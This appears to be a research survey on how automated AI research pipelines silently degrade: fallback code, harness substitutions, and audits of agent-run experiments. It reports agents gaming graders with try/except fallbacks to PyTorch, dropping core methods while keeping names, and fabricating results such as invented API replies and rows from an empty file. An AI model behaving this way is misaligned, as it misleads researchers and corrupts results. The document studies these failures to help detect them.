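The contract can also be wrong, because a model writes the plan behind it. In a competition on identifying birds from recordings, the task description did not make clear how the audio files matched the labels. The planning agent guessed wrongly, the code followed the plan, and the program crashed. If the wrong matching had produced a table of the expected shape, iML would probably have accepted it. The checks also require every program to be divided into parts with an agreed interface, which is a fairly mild restriction because the model can still choose any method within each part.

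### Building only from validated tools

*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, by Zhou, Qian and Leung, presents ESFlow, a system for analysing the output of a climate model, especially rivers and water on land. ESFlow does not let the language model write analysis code. Experts wrote and validated its 24 tools, about 5,000 lines of Python. The language model reads a catalogue of these tools and writes a short list of steps, with the settings for each one. ESFlow checks the list against the catalogue before running it. If a step fails, ESFlow skips every later step that depends on it.

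Zhou and colleagues gave seven tasks to six models, four times each, and compared ESFlow with asking the same models to write a Python script. They then allowed each crashed run up to three rounds of repair. The table shows the outcomes of the 168 runs under each condition.

| Condition | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Visibly wrong | Crashed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESFlow, first attempt | 137 | 8 | 0 | 23 |
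| ESFlow, after repair | 143 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Free code, first attempt | 9 | 27 | 21 | 111 |
| Free code, after repair | 15 | 66 | 37 | 50 |

On the first attempt, 82% of the ESFlow runs were correct, compared with 5% of the free scripts. Repair made the free scripts more misleading. It got 61 crashed scripts to finish, but only 6 gave the correct result and 39 gave plausible wrong numbers. An error message helps a model fix a wrong file path, but it doesn't reveal a missing unit conversion. One GPT-5 script did not account for grid cells that are partly ocean, yet its regional averages were within 1% to 2% of the correct values.

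The comparison favours ESFlow somewhat. A run counted as correct only if its numbers exactly matched those from a hand-written reference workflow, so a script that used a different but defensible method would count as wrong. This scoring rule can't explain the 111 runs that crashed or left out a required output, so ESFlow's advantage is probably real, even if 5% is too low a figure for free code.

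Validated tools can still produce wrong results when a model chooses the wrong settings for them. All eight plausible but wrong results from ESFlow came from one small model, o4-mini. Its most consistent mistake was to read "1985–1989" as only the years 1985 and 1989, which the tool accepted because both are valid years.

ESFlow restricts the model the most of these designs. It cannot run an analysis that the tools don't cover, and its lists of steps cannot include conditions such as "if this fails, do that". A new method, which is often the point of a research project, needs a new tool that someone must first write and validate. The tools also need maintenance, because a change in the climate model's output format could make them return wrong numbers without an error. Zhou and colleagues report that when a request falls outside the catalogue, some models still build a workflow from the available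 tools.

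## How does a failed component become a weaker run that looks successful?

A failed import and an exception handler that catches the error are enough to turn a broken component into a weaker run that looks successful. Suppose a pipeline is testing a new loss function, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. The language model has written the new loss in margin_loss.py. The program below is a made-up example.

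```python
import importlib
import torch.nn.functional as F

def load_loss(name):
    try:
        return importlib.import_module(name).loss
    except Exception:
        return F.cross_entropy

requested = "margin_loss"
loss_fn = load_loss(requested)
accuracy = train_and_test(loss_fn)
print(f"{requested}: {accuracy:.1f}%")
```

The file margin_loss.py imports a package that the container lacks, so Python raises a ModuleNotFoundError. The handler in load_loss catches it and returns cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Both losses take predictions and correct labels and return a number, so the training code works with either. Training finishes, and the program prints a line such as "margin_loss: 80.2%" and exits with code 0. If the pipeline copies that line into a results table, the table lists cross-entropy's accuracy under the new loss's name.

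The accuracy is a real measurement, but it has the wrong label because the last line prints the requested configuration instead of the function the run actually used, which is whichever one "loss_fn" holds.

The failure may affect only some of the runs. Researchers usually repeat an experiment with different random seeds, and a pipeline may spread these runs over several machines. If four of ten machines have an older container without the package, four runs use cross-entropy and six use the new loss. The table then averages results from two methods and reports them under one name.

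In this example, the generated program contains the fallback. Other components can fail in the same way, such as a generated GPU routine that calls the standard PyTorch library instead of doing the computation itself. The agent or the harness can also make the substitution.

### When the agent changes the experiment

One of the four projects that Trehan and Chopra describe was meant to combine two existing methods: a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what will happen next in an uncertain environment, and a tree search, which plans by exploring branching sequences of possible actions. The new idea was to train the two together, so that planning errors would improve the predictions.

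The coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time and a training loop that gave it whole batches. After an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its training steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code then rewrote the training script as an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. The agent described the new version as preserving the core of the project. It still trained its parts jointly, but it no longer included the tree search, which was half of the idea.

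The program kept the name "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search. A separate model that reviewed the output flagged the substitution, calling the name a misnomer and recommending that the change be documented. The scores could not have exposed the substitution, because the test was a simple grid game in which both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe and tied at 0.0.

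Another project used Dreamer, which normally learns a world model by reconstructing the pixels of images. The plan was to train the world model to reproduce a vision-language model's representation of each image instead. The agent rewrote Dreamer in a different framework and by mistake passed it zeros in place of the environment's rewards, so the part that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from. The agent also added a call to "detach()", which stops the training signal from flowing back through a value. The program still computed the new loss, but the loss could no longer train the part of the model it was written for.

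The baseline in this project performed 95% below published results, so comparing the two versions would have revealed nothing about the new loss, whichever scored higher. The reviewing model also detected this and rated the experiment's fidelity to the plan as low.

In a third project, the code put the heavy computation behind an optional setting, and a note in the file called the code a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation". The note is accurate, but only someone who opens the file will see it. Trehan and Chopra found that models often reported success despite clear failures, and they trace this to evaluations that relied on reports from the coding stage instead of the raw logs. A substitution can go unreported at that point even if the agent mentioned it earlier.

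Four projects are too few to show how often such drift happens, but it still occurs with newer agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that frontier agents could do all the engineering in two research projects, yet it lists instruction drift among the five main causes of failure. Other substitutions begin with a missing file. In one case from *Beyond Execution* (2026), an agent trained a model from scratch after the pretrained weights failed to download.

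### When the harness makes the substitution

A fallback in the harness is usually deliberate, because the harness's builders want every run to return something. *AutoManifold* (Susam, Kang and Mu, 2026) describes a pipeline that designs algorithms for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map. The pipeline first tries each generated algorithm on 500 rows of data. If the code fails, a model gets two attempts to repair it, or five in one mode. If the repairs fail, most modes run t-SNE, a well-known algorithm for the same job.

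t-SNE is also one of the three established methods that Susam and colleagues use for comparison. A generated algorithm that fell back would therefore be t-SNE competing against t-SNE, perhaps with different settings. The pipeline guards against this by recording whether it used a fallback and why. The extra repair attempts also mean that the versions under comparison do not have the same chance of ending in a fallback.

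Strict validation can miss a substitution. *SEVerA* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's outputs against a formal contract. If several attempts all fail to satisfy the contract, the system runs a simpler program already proved to satisfy it. Every output then passes, but those from the simpler program typically score poorly on the actual task.

A harness may also switch to a different model rather than a different method. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, used a Gemini model to prepare its data and switched to an OpenAI model when a call failed repeatedly. It reports every switch, which affected 7 of 302 papers and 1 of 518 student categories. So few switches probably had a negligible effect on the benchmark, but they were not random. A safety filter blocked the one student category, possibly because it combined a young child, a disability and severe distress.

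Raj and Sahu had a much higher fallback rate. Their pipeline uses a small model to write code and switches to another model if the answers keep naming packages that do not exist. It switched for 86 of 300 prompts. The rate rose from zero for data-engineering prompts to more than half for the most adversarial ones, so a comparison between groups of prompts would partly compare the two models.

A fallback can also change the machine on which code is timed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train models to write fast programs, which requires accurate timing. They compared isolated servers with the busy machines that run the training. On the training machines, the ranking of unchanged code against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. A harness that switched to those machines whenever the servers failed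 to respond could badly distort the scores. Even a low failure rate would matter, because a program has to pass many tests. If each of 30 tests had an independent 2% chance of running on the wrong machine, about 45% of programs would have at least one bad timing.

### Unequal fallback rates

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) has the clearest figures on a harness fallback. The study used 500 real issues from open-source projects to test whether written guidance about a code base helps an agent fix bugs. One version of the agent had no guidance, another had a fixed description of the code with general advice, and a third had guidance that a model had refined by practising on made-up bugs. If the agent produced no patch within 200 steps, the harness prompted the same model to write one in a single attempt.

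Over four trials, the harness made roughly 1,400 of these last attempts. Only 96 produced a patch that the tests could evaluate, and 5 of those fixed the issue. Among patches from the agent's normal loop that the tests could evaluate, 60.1% fixed the issue.

| Guidance | Issues that went to the fallback | Issues resolved | Share resolved among the other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 25.5% | 34% |
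| Fixed description | 30.8% | 28.3% | 41% |
| Refined guidance | 14.8% | 33.0% | 39% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and leaves out the five fixes from the fallback. Refined guidance resolved the most issues overall, but the fixed description does slightly better when the fallback cases are excluded. This doesn't show that the fixed description leads to better patches. The agent with the fixed description fell back on more issues, and these were probably harder than average, so the issues left in its row may be easier. Neither column measures patch quality alone, because the guidance also affects which issues reach the fallback.

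Shepard and Albrecht's main result still holds, since they set out to measure how many issues the whole system resolves. Among patches that the tests could evaluate, the three versions had similar success rates, so they conclude that refined guidance increases the number of usable patches but not their quality. Without the fallback figures, a reader could easily have assumed that the patches themselves were better.

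In another experiment, they gave Nemotron guidance that a different model had refined. Compared with Nemotron using guidance it had refined itself, the number of fallbacks rose from 3 to 324, and the share of issues resolved fell from 27.0% to 13.2%. Patches from its normal loop succeeded about as often as before (37.9% against 38.5%), but Nemotron had started writing long analyses instead of running commands, and often never reached a patch. The overall drop could make it look as though the guidance had made Nemotron much worse at fixing bugs.

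### How much of a gain disappears

When the fallback is the baseline itself, as in the loader example, the loss is easy to calculate. Let B be the baseline's average score and G the true gain from the new method. If a fraction f of the runs used the baseline, the average score under the new method's name is (1 − f) × (B + G) + f × B. Subtracting B leaves the expected gain:

measured gain = (1 − f) × G

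Suppose the new loss adds 3.0 points of accuracy, but four of the ten runs fell back to cross-entropy. The expected gain in the table is then 0.6 × 3.0, or 1.8 points. If the runs are equally noisy, it takes about 2.8 times as many of them to tell this smaller gain from chance, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

The expected gain is smaller if the fallback performs below the baseline, as a hasty rewrite might. If each degraded run scores 2 points less than the baseline, the expected gain falls from 1.8 to 1.0. If each scores 4.5 points less, the expected gain is zero, even though six of the ten runs worked correctly.

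Shepard and Albrecht's results at a lower limit of 25 steps may show a similar effect. Between 44% and 68% of issues went to the fallback, and the three versions resolved nearly the same share, from 21.8% to 24.4%. Fallback is probably only part of the explanation, because an agent with so few steps also has little chance to use the guidance.

If every run falls back, f is 1 and the expected gain is zero. The average score then makes a working idea look the same as one that was tried and failed. If the seeds were identical and training was fully repeatable, the scores would match the baseline's exactly, which might make someone suspicious. Different seeds would produce a small random difference, which the paper could report as a slight improvement.

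*When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes such a failure in a tool that finds opportunities for academics to promote their research. A model's answer reached its length limit and stopped halfway. The tool's repair routine turned the fragment into a data structure with the wrong labels. The next function could not match the labels, so it scored every item zero, and the user received an empty list. The developer at first thought there were no good matches that week. Within days the same fault appeared in two other parts of the tool, again with no warning.

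### Correcting for the degraded runs

Someone who knows the fallback rate could try to recover the 3.0 by dividing 1.8 by 0.6. This works only if the fallback performs exactly like the baseline and occurs at random. Medical trials have the same problem when patients do not receive their assigned treatment, and the correction can be far off in those trials.

*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) discusses a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages. The distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children meant to get the vitamin. Infant mortality was about 40% lower in the group assigned to receive it, but the estimated reduction among children the distribution could reach was more than 70%. Adjusting only for the number of children missed, by dividing 40% by 0.8, gives just 50%. The gap implies that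 the missed children were at higher risk, so their deaths had a large effect on the result. Research runs are likely to show the same pattern, since the hardest tasks cause the most crashes and timeouts.

Leaving out the degraded runs can be even more misleading. Suppose the baseline scores 80 on six easy datasets and 60 on four hard ones, for an average of 72. The new method scores 83 on the easy datasets and falls back on the hard ones. If the pipeline drops the four failures and compares 83 with 72, the gain appears to be 11 points. Comparing both methods on the same six datasets gives the correct gain of 3 points for those datasets, but doesn't measure performance on the hard ones. Dodd and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut in medical trials because the patients who stick to different treatments are rarely comparable. In a pipeline, unlike in most trials, it is possible to fix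 the import and run the four experiments again.

Silent fallback can also reverse the ranking of two new methods. According to *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, an effect shrinks if equal numbers of patients in each group receive the other group's treatment. If the numbers are unequal, the error can go in either direction, and a larger trial does not remove it. If one new method adds 3.0 points but falls back in half its runs, and another adds 2.0 points and never falls back, the measured gains are 1.5 and 2.0. The weaker method ranks first, and more runs would only make that wrong ranking look more certain.

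### Ablations and searches

An ablation removes one component to measure what it contributed. Suppose a complete system scores 83 with the new loss and 80 with cross-entropy, so the loss contributes 3 points. If the new loss fails to import in the complete system, both versions use cross-entropy and score about 80, and the loss appears to contribute nothing. A researcher might then remove it to simplify the system, or publish the finding that it doesn't help.

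An ablation can also overstate how much a component contributes. Removing one component may break the import of another, which then falls back to something weaker. If the removal alone lowers the score from 83 to 80 and the fallback lowers it to 78, the removed component appears to contribute 5 points instead of 3.

Fallbacks do more damage in a search, because each score influences what the pipeline tries next. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes better ways to train language models, and a model then writes and runs the code. In each round, the system asks for new variants of ideas that beat the baseline. It also asks for entirely new ideas, and for these it shows the model a random sample of earlier ones.

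Whether an idea got a score depended heavily on which model implemented it. On one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully 84% of the time when the same model wrote the code and 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. Newer models would probably complete more runs. These failures were at least visible, because a failed run produced no valid score.

If the failed runs had silently used the baseline instead, each would have scored close to the baseline, with random variation putting roughly half of them slightly above it. The search would then have dropped some good ideas without testing them and produced variants of others that had never run. Picking the best result makes this worse. If baseline scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 80 fallback runs will score about 1.2 points above the average, and the pipeline will record that gain under the idea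 the run was named after.

Si and colleagues also used the scores as a reward to train a model that proposes ideas, and gave any failed run a reward of zero. On one task, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 by the end. The average reward rose, but the best result did not improve. The longer the model had reasoned about an idea, the less likely the code was to run, so training probably favoured ideas that were easy to implement. Si and colleagues acknowledge that promising ideas that could not be run added noise to the reward.

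On their other task, the reward was the accuracy of the trained model, and the baseline reached 48%. If the model that writes the code were trained on the same reward, a program that crashed would earn 0, while one that caught its own error and ran the baseline would earn about 0.48.

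## Why do models write code that hides its own failures?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that score well. If code that catches its own error scores higher than code that crashes, a model may learn to catch errors. Models may also be imitating cautious production code, or responding to instructions and time limits that encourage finishing. These explanations are compatible, and much of the evidence fits more than one. The evidence is strongest for reinforcement learning, because in one case researchers saw a fallback receive a higher reward.

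### Kernels that called PyTorch

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Each task supplies a working version in PyTorch and asks for a faster one in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its processors. An evaluator compares the outputs of the two versions on random inputs. A kernel with wrong outputs scores 0, and a correct one scores:

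score = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time ÷ the kernel's running time)

In early experiments with smaller models, some generated programs put a faulty CUDA kernel inside a `try` block and called PyTorch's own version in the `except` block. The evaluator accepted these programs because their outputs were correct. It did not check which code had produced them, so it was comparing PyTorch with itself. In the published example, the program prints a message that the custom kernel failed to compile and that it is using the default instead. The message did not affect the score, which depended only on outputs and speed.

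A fallback that runs at PyTorch's speed scores about 1.3 under this formula. A correct, genuine kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch scores only 0.8, so the fallback outscores it as well as failed attempts.

The training method made this worse. For each task, it generated 16 answers and compared each score with the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If 15 answers fail and one falls back to PyTorch, the fallback scores nearly four standard deviations above the average, however small its reward. If half the answers succeed with equal scores, each success is only one standard deviation above. Training therefore reinforces a fallback most strongly on tasks the model can't yet do.

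Baronio and colleagues switched to a larger model, QwQ-32B, which could solve more of the tasks without shortcuts. They also gave zero reward to any kernel containing "try" or "except". The finished model, Kevin, wrote a correct kernel for 82% of 100 new tasks when allowed many attempts, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, so the ban did not prevent learning. But on tasks that combined several operations, the larger model took another shortcut. It rewrote the easy operations and left the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to answers that used PyTorch's own functions for these operations.

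### What the ban costs

The rule against "try" and "except" is easy to apply, but because it bans the words whatever the code does, it also rules out handlers that don't hide failures, such as one that adds detail to an error and raises it again, or one that frees memory before the program stops. Kernels seldom need exception handling, so this was probably a minor problem here. It would be a bigger problem for a research script that downloads data or reads thousands of files, a few of which may be damaged.

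The rule also misses any fallback written without those words. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six shortcuts that appeared in training, so the problem is not limited to small models. In one, which it calls "ghost optimization", the program contains an optimised branch but always runs the baseline instead. In another, the kernel runs but the program ignores its output.

*Dr. Kernel* (2026) uses a more precise rule that marks a program as incorrect if it runs no custom kernel. The rule permits ordinary exception handling but catches programs whose custom kernel is in a branch that never runs. On its own, it would still pass a program that runs a trivial kernel and leaves the real computation to PyTorch.

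### Training incentives in ordinary code

GPU kernels are an unusual case, because the evaluator always has a correct substitute available for the program to call. But another of Baronio and colleagues' experiments supports the broader claim that training rewards code for not crashing. When they gave partial credit for kernels that compiled or ran, the model began to produce kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

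In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's coding style depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers code that catches errors and returns a fallback, while users prefer code that stops immediately, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the copies write different code, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

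Højmark and colleagues did the same for two purely stylistic features, including the choice between single and double quotation marks. The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, averaged over all three features and 14 sets of coding tasks. This suggests that defensive error handling is partly a response to what the model expects to score well. The average does not isolate error handling, although the three features gave similar results. A larger limitation is that the experiment can't show whether real graders reward fallbacks, because the models' belief about the grader came from invented documents.

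Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model trained without access to the grader's tests learned to test its code more honestly. One task required default values to work in both named and unnamed functions. The untrained model handled only unnamed functions, tested only those, and failed. The trained model started from the named example in the specification and looked for cases that would prove its reading wrong. So what a model learns depends on which failures the grader can detect. But hidden tests would not have exposed the PyTorch fallback, because its outputs were correct on every input.

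### Exception swallowing in agent-written code

If the training explanation is right, models should hide errors more often than people do. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 files attributed to coding agents with 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. A rule-based scanner found 263 cases of suppressed or overly broad exception handling in the agents' files and 185 in the human ones, a difference of 42%. It found 33 cases of fallback code in the agents' files and 35 in the human ones. Agents therefore seem to suppress exceptions more often than people do, but this comparison gives no evidence that they write more fallbacks.

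The results for Python, the main language of research code, are less stable. The agents' Python files had more than twice as many serious problems per file as the human ones (0.293 against 0.129), but the rates were about equal in an earlier pilot with 100 Python files in each group. The scanner can't distinguish a harmful handler from a deliberate one, and Parris, who built it, did not match the files by type of software. The comparison also doesn't show what causes the difference. Parris proposes comparing a model before and after training on human feedback, which would test the training explanation much more directly.

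### Imitation and missing context

Models learn to program largely from existing code, and much of that code has good reason to keep running after an error. An online shop, for example, should still load if its recommendation service fails. In an experiment, the same pattern can replace the method under test. But if models only imitated people, their code should swallow exceptions about as often as human code does, and Parris found that it does so more often. This is weak evidence against imitation as the whole explanation, since the agents may have been working on different kinds of software than the people were, or models may have learned more from some kinds of code than from others.

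A model may also write a broad handler because it does not know enough about the rest of the program. Catching a specific exception requires knowing which errors the called code can raise and which the caller can handle. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests this explanation for a related pattern in Java, where several models raised generic exceptions instead of specific ones.

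Missing information explains at most part of why models write code that hides failures. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of coding tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in a single fact. For example, the repository in one version might show that a certain failure cannot occur, so no guard against it is needed. Even when the relevant fact was available, eight models took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the agent software. These precautions include backups and repeated tests as well as fallbacks, so the figures don't measure how often agents write fallback code. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at avoiding unnecessary precautions.

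Agents also miss many of the problems that do need attention. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), 11 models resolved 60.7% of tasks on average, but only 14.8% when success also required handling defects that the task description did not mention. This may be part of the reason models write broad exception handlers, which catch errors the model has not anticipated.

### Pressure to finish

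An agent is usually told to deliver something within a limited number of steps or hours. Claude Code dropped the tree search from Trehan and Chopra's experiment after repeatedly hitting the cloud service's time limits. One case cannot show that the limits caused the change, but a larger study of failed runs shows what agents tend to do when a task goes wrong.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on 89 command-line tasks. Another model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them and made the final decisions. The labels marked the decisive error, which determined that the run would fail, and the point after which the agent never recovered. In half the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and passed the point of no recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of failure typically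 came around step 16.

The table shows what the agents mainly did after the point of no recovery.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

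Fabrication was the main behaviour in 15% of failed runs, but it occurred at some point in 26%. It began at or after the point of no recovery in 84% of cases, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate success in response to failure. This is plausible, but the timing may partly reflect how they defined that point. An agent that invents a success has usually stopped trying to fix the problem, so the annotators would tend to place the point of no recovery at the step where the fabrication began.

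In one failed run, an agent using Gemini had to set up a shared folder at /srv/shared. It tried "sudo", which runs other commands with administrator rights, and got a "command not found" error. The agent treated this as a lack of permission, although the error meant only that sudo was not installed. It then created the folder in its own home directory instead of at /srv/shared, set the access rights and checked them there, and the check passed.

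These results fit the idea that pressure to finish encourages substitution, but don't establish it, because the study did not vary the instructions or the time limits. The benchmark gives no credit for partial work, so an agent that admits failure scores the same zero as one that invents a success. Newer models may behave differently.

Agents could avoid some substitutions by asking what to do, but they rarely ask, and in an unattended pipeline there may be nobody to answer. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real coding sessions and finds that agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

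### Instructions against hiding errors

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that forbids broad exception handlers and "success-shaped fallbacks". The prompt also tells the coding model to report errors openly instead of suppressing them.

Presumably OpenAI had seen this behaviour often enough to think it worth a rule, but we cannot tell from the rule how common the behaviour is or what causes it. The guide does not compare the model's code with and without the rule, so it provides no evidence that the instruction works. Agents sometimes ignore direct instructions, as Trehan and Chopra's agent did when it skipped the search for a current version of the Hanabi software.

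The same prompt also includes instructions to persist until the task is finished and to have a "bias to action". If a required package is missing, these instructions may encourage the substitution that the error-handling rule forbids. However, the prompt also allows the model to end with an explicit statement of what is blocking it and a question. A research pipeline can use this option only if its harness accepts such a statement as a result and marks the run as failed.

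### Fallbacks that are good engineering

Some fallbacks are sensible. Under OpenAI's prompt, for example, the model should search files with a fast tool called rg and use alternatives if rg is not installed. A slower tool can find the same lines, so the substitution normally doesn't affect the finished code.

A fallback is acceptable in an experiment if the plan names the substitute and the conditions for using it, the saved result identifies which version ran, and the substitute produces an equivalent result. The PyTorch fallback printed a message, but the evaluator did not record that message with the score, so anyone reading the score would have attributed it to the custom kernel.

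Whether a substitute is equivalent depends on what the experiment measures. PyTorch gave the same outputs as a correct CUDA kernel, but the task was to write a faster kernel, so the substitute was not equivalent. Running a trained model on a CPU instead of a GPU should barely change its accuracy, but it would invalidate a measurement of its speed. AutoManifold's switch to t-SNE is recorded, but a different algorithm is not equivalent when the experiment compares algorithms. The score can still be useful if it is labeled t-SNE.

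Even a declared fallback can run because of a failure it was never meant to handle. In LACUNA, generated code can itself ask a model for more code. Zhao and colleagues (not the group that studied failed runs) warn that a try statement around the outer request also catches failures from these inner requests, even unrelated ones, so the outer fallback could run by mistake. LACUNA can therefore return either the result or the compiler's error messages as an ordinary value instead of raising an exception, so the program can handle each failure at the request that caused it.

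## How often do automated research runs degrade without saying so?

Several audits from 2026 compared automated research with what it was supposed to do. Depending on the audit, about 30% to 60% of the runs or papers had at least one problem, such as a missing experiment or a method that didn't match the code. None of the audits counted silent fallbacks separately, and many of the problems they found were of other kinds.

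### Thirty reproductions of published papers

*Beyond Execution* describes ABE-Ralph, a system in which a language model tries to reproduce a published machine-learning paper. A contract lists the paper's claims, datasets, required components and baselines, and sets limits on time and hardware. ABE-Ralph takes the model through eight steps and checks the numbers, the report and the code against the contract. It is meant to catch runs that finish with believable numbers but never test the paper's claims.

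The developers reported 30 runs in August 2026, each for a different well-known method. About 93% of the runs executed successfully, but 17 of the 30 had at least one of five kinds of problem that ABE-Ralph looks for.

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | Only 4 of 12 planned conditions ran for DDIM, an image generator |
| Silent change of protocol | 6 | A model trained from scratch instead of starting from pretrained weights |
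| Core method replaced or not tested | 5 | The baselines for SimCLR, an image-learning method, never ran |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | A vision transformer lost to the older networks it was meant to beat |
| Results saved under the wrong name | 2 | The results file contained "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

The categories overlap heavily. Of the 17 runs with problems, 16 were incomplete. Eleven changed the protocol or failed to test the core method, and at least 10 of those were also incomplete.

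One of the worst cases involved retrieval-augmented generation, in which a text generator answers questions using documents that a search component finds. According to the main text, the generator failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a function that looked up exactly matching strings. This matched the expected metrics without any training. According to the appendix, the search component failed in the same experiment, and the generator answered without retrieved documents. It got 1.8% of answers right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. The two accounts differ on which component failed and whether the score would have revealed the failure.

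In the other case, the pretrained weights for PEGASUS, a model that writes summaries, failed to download, so the agent trained it from scratch on 50,000 examples. It then scored 32% below one older model and 55% below another, although the original paper had reported the best results of its time. The scores were real, but they came from a different experiment because the agent's model did not use the original pretrained weights.

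These categories mix incomplete experiments, fabricated results and silent fallbacks. An experiment is incomplete if part of it never ran, which does little harm if the report says so. A result is fabricated if no run produced it. In a silent fallback, a run produced the result, but with an undisclosed substitute. The PEGASUS case is a silent fallback. The SimCLR experiment is incomplete because its baselines are missing, even though the audit also lists them under the core method. In a run on PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error, all nine attempts at continuous control (such as simulated walking) crashed. The report still claimed success at continuous control based on a simple pole-balancing game, although no result supported that claim.

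By this reading, only three of the 30 runs (retrieval, PEGASUS and PPO) clearly relied on something simpler after a component failed. Others may have too, but the descriptions often give no cause. ABE-Ralph also assigns its categories partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "never started", so the counts depend on how the reviews are worded. The incomplete runs may reflect the limits of the hardware more than those of the model, an unspecified version of Claude. In the published example, the contract allows one laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory for at most 18 hours.

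### Tasks that cannot be completed honestly

For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 research tasks in 11 categories and designed each task to tempt the agent into some kind of misconduct. For example, a data file might be empty or a required service unavailable. They gave every task to seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and judged the 231 runs by hand using checklists.

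The judges found misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. Including runs with flawed but not dishonest work brings the total to 34.2%. The number of tasks with misconduct ranged from 1 of 33 for Claude to 12 of 33 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. These figures come from tasks that contain a trap, so the rate in ordinary research could be much lower.

Missing tools caused the most problems. Some tasks required the agent to call a particular language model through its maker's API but supplied no access key. In this category, which also covers fixed software versions, 20 of 21 runs had a problem and 7 involved misconduct. In one run, Qwen3.5 invented the API's entire reply, including a message ID and usage statistics, and wrote its report as if the call had succeeded.

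"Specification downgrade", the category that sounds most like silent fallback, is when an agent simplifies the method and claims to have followed the instructions. This happened in only 1 of 21 runs. But in at least two of the three tasks, the agent only has to apply a given formula to data it already has. The low rate therefore suggests that models seldom simplify a method without a reason, but it is little evidence of what they do when the intended method breaks.

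In another category, the data were missing or badly incomplete. One file of sensor readings contained column names but no rows. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines that did not appear in the file, and recommended a maintenance schedule for them.

Yang and colleagues also used the missing-data tasks to test the effect of pressure to finish. Their normal prompt forbade the agent to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty. They ran the three tasks three times on each model with these instructions and three times without them.

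| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 63 | 63 |
| Used made-up data | 36 | 35 |
| Did not disclose it | 13 | 2 |

The pressure had almost no effect on whether agents made up data, but it had a large effect on whether they admitted it. This evidence rests on only three tasks, but it is stronger than the evidence from the study of failed command-line runs, which did not vary the instructions. The 34.2% comes from agents that were told not to stop, so a pipeline that lets its agent give up would probably see less concealment.

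The paper's abstract states that all seven models generated synthetic data in these tasks. This behaviour is common, but the table of repeated runs contradicts the abstract, because GPT-5.2 generated none in its 18 runs.

### Claims checked against the code

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited finished papers instead of setting new tasks. Its tool, FabScore, uses a coding agent to extract the numerical results and figure labels from a paper. The agent compares each one with the code and any saved logs, and runs the experiment if the comparison is inconclusive. It then marks each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated.

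"Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between the paper and the code, or between the reported and actual results, whatever the cause. A silent fallback would therefore count as a fabrication, and so would an unintentional bug in a formula.

Of 6,978 claims in 144 papers, FabScore verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8% and marked 21.2% as fabricated. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author.

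| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
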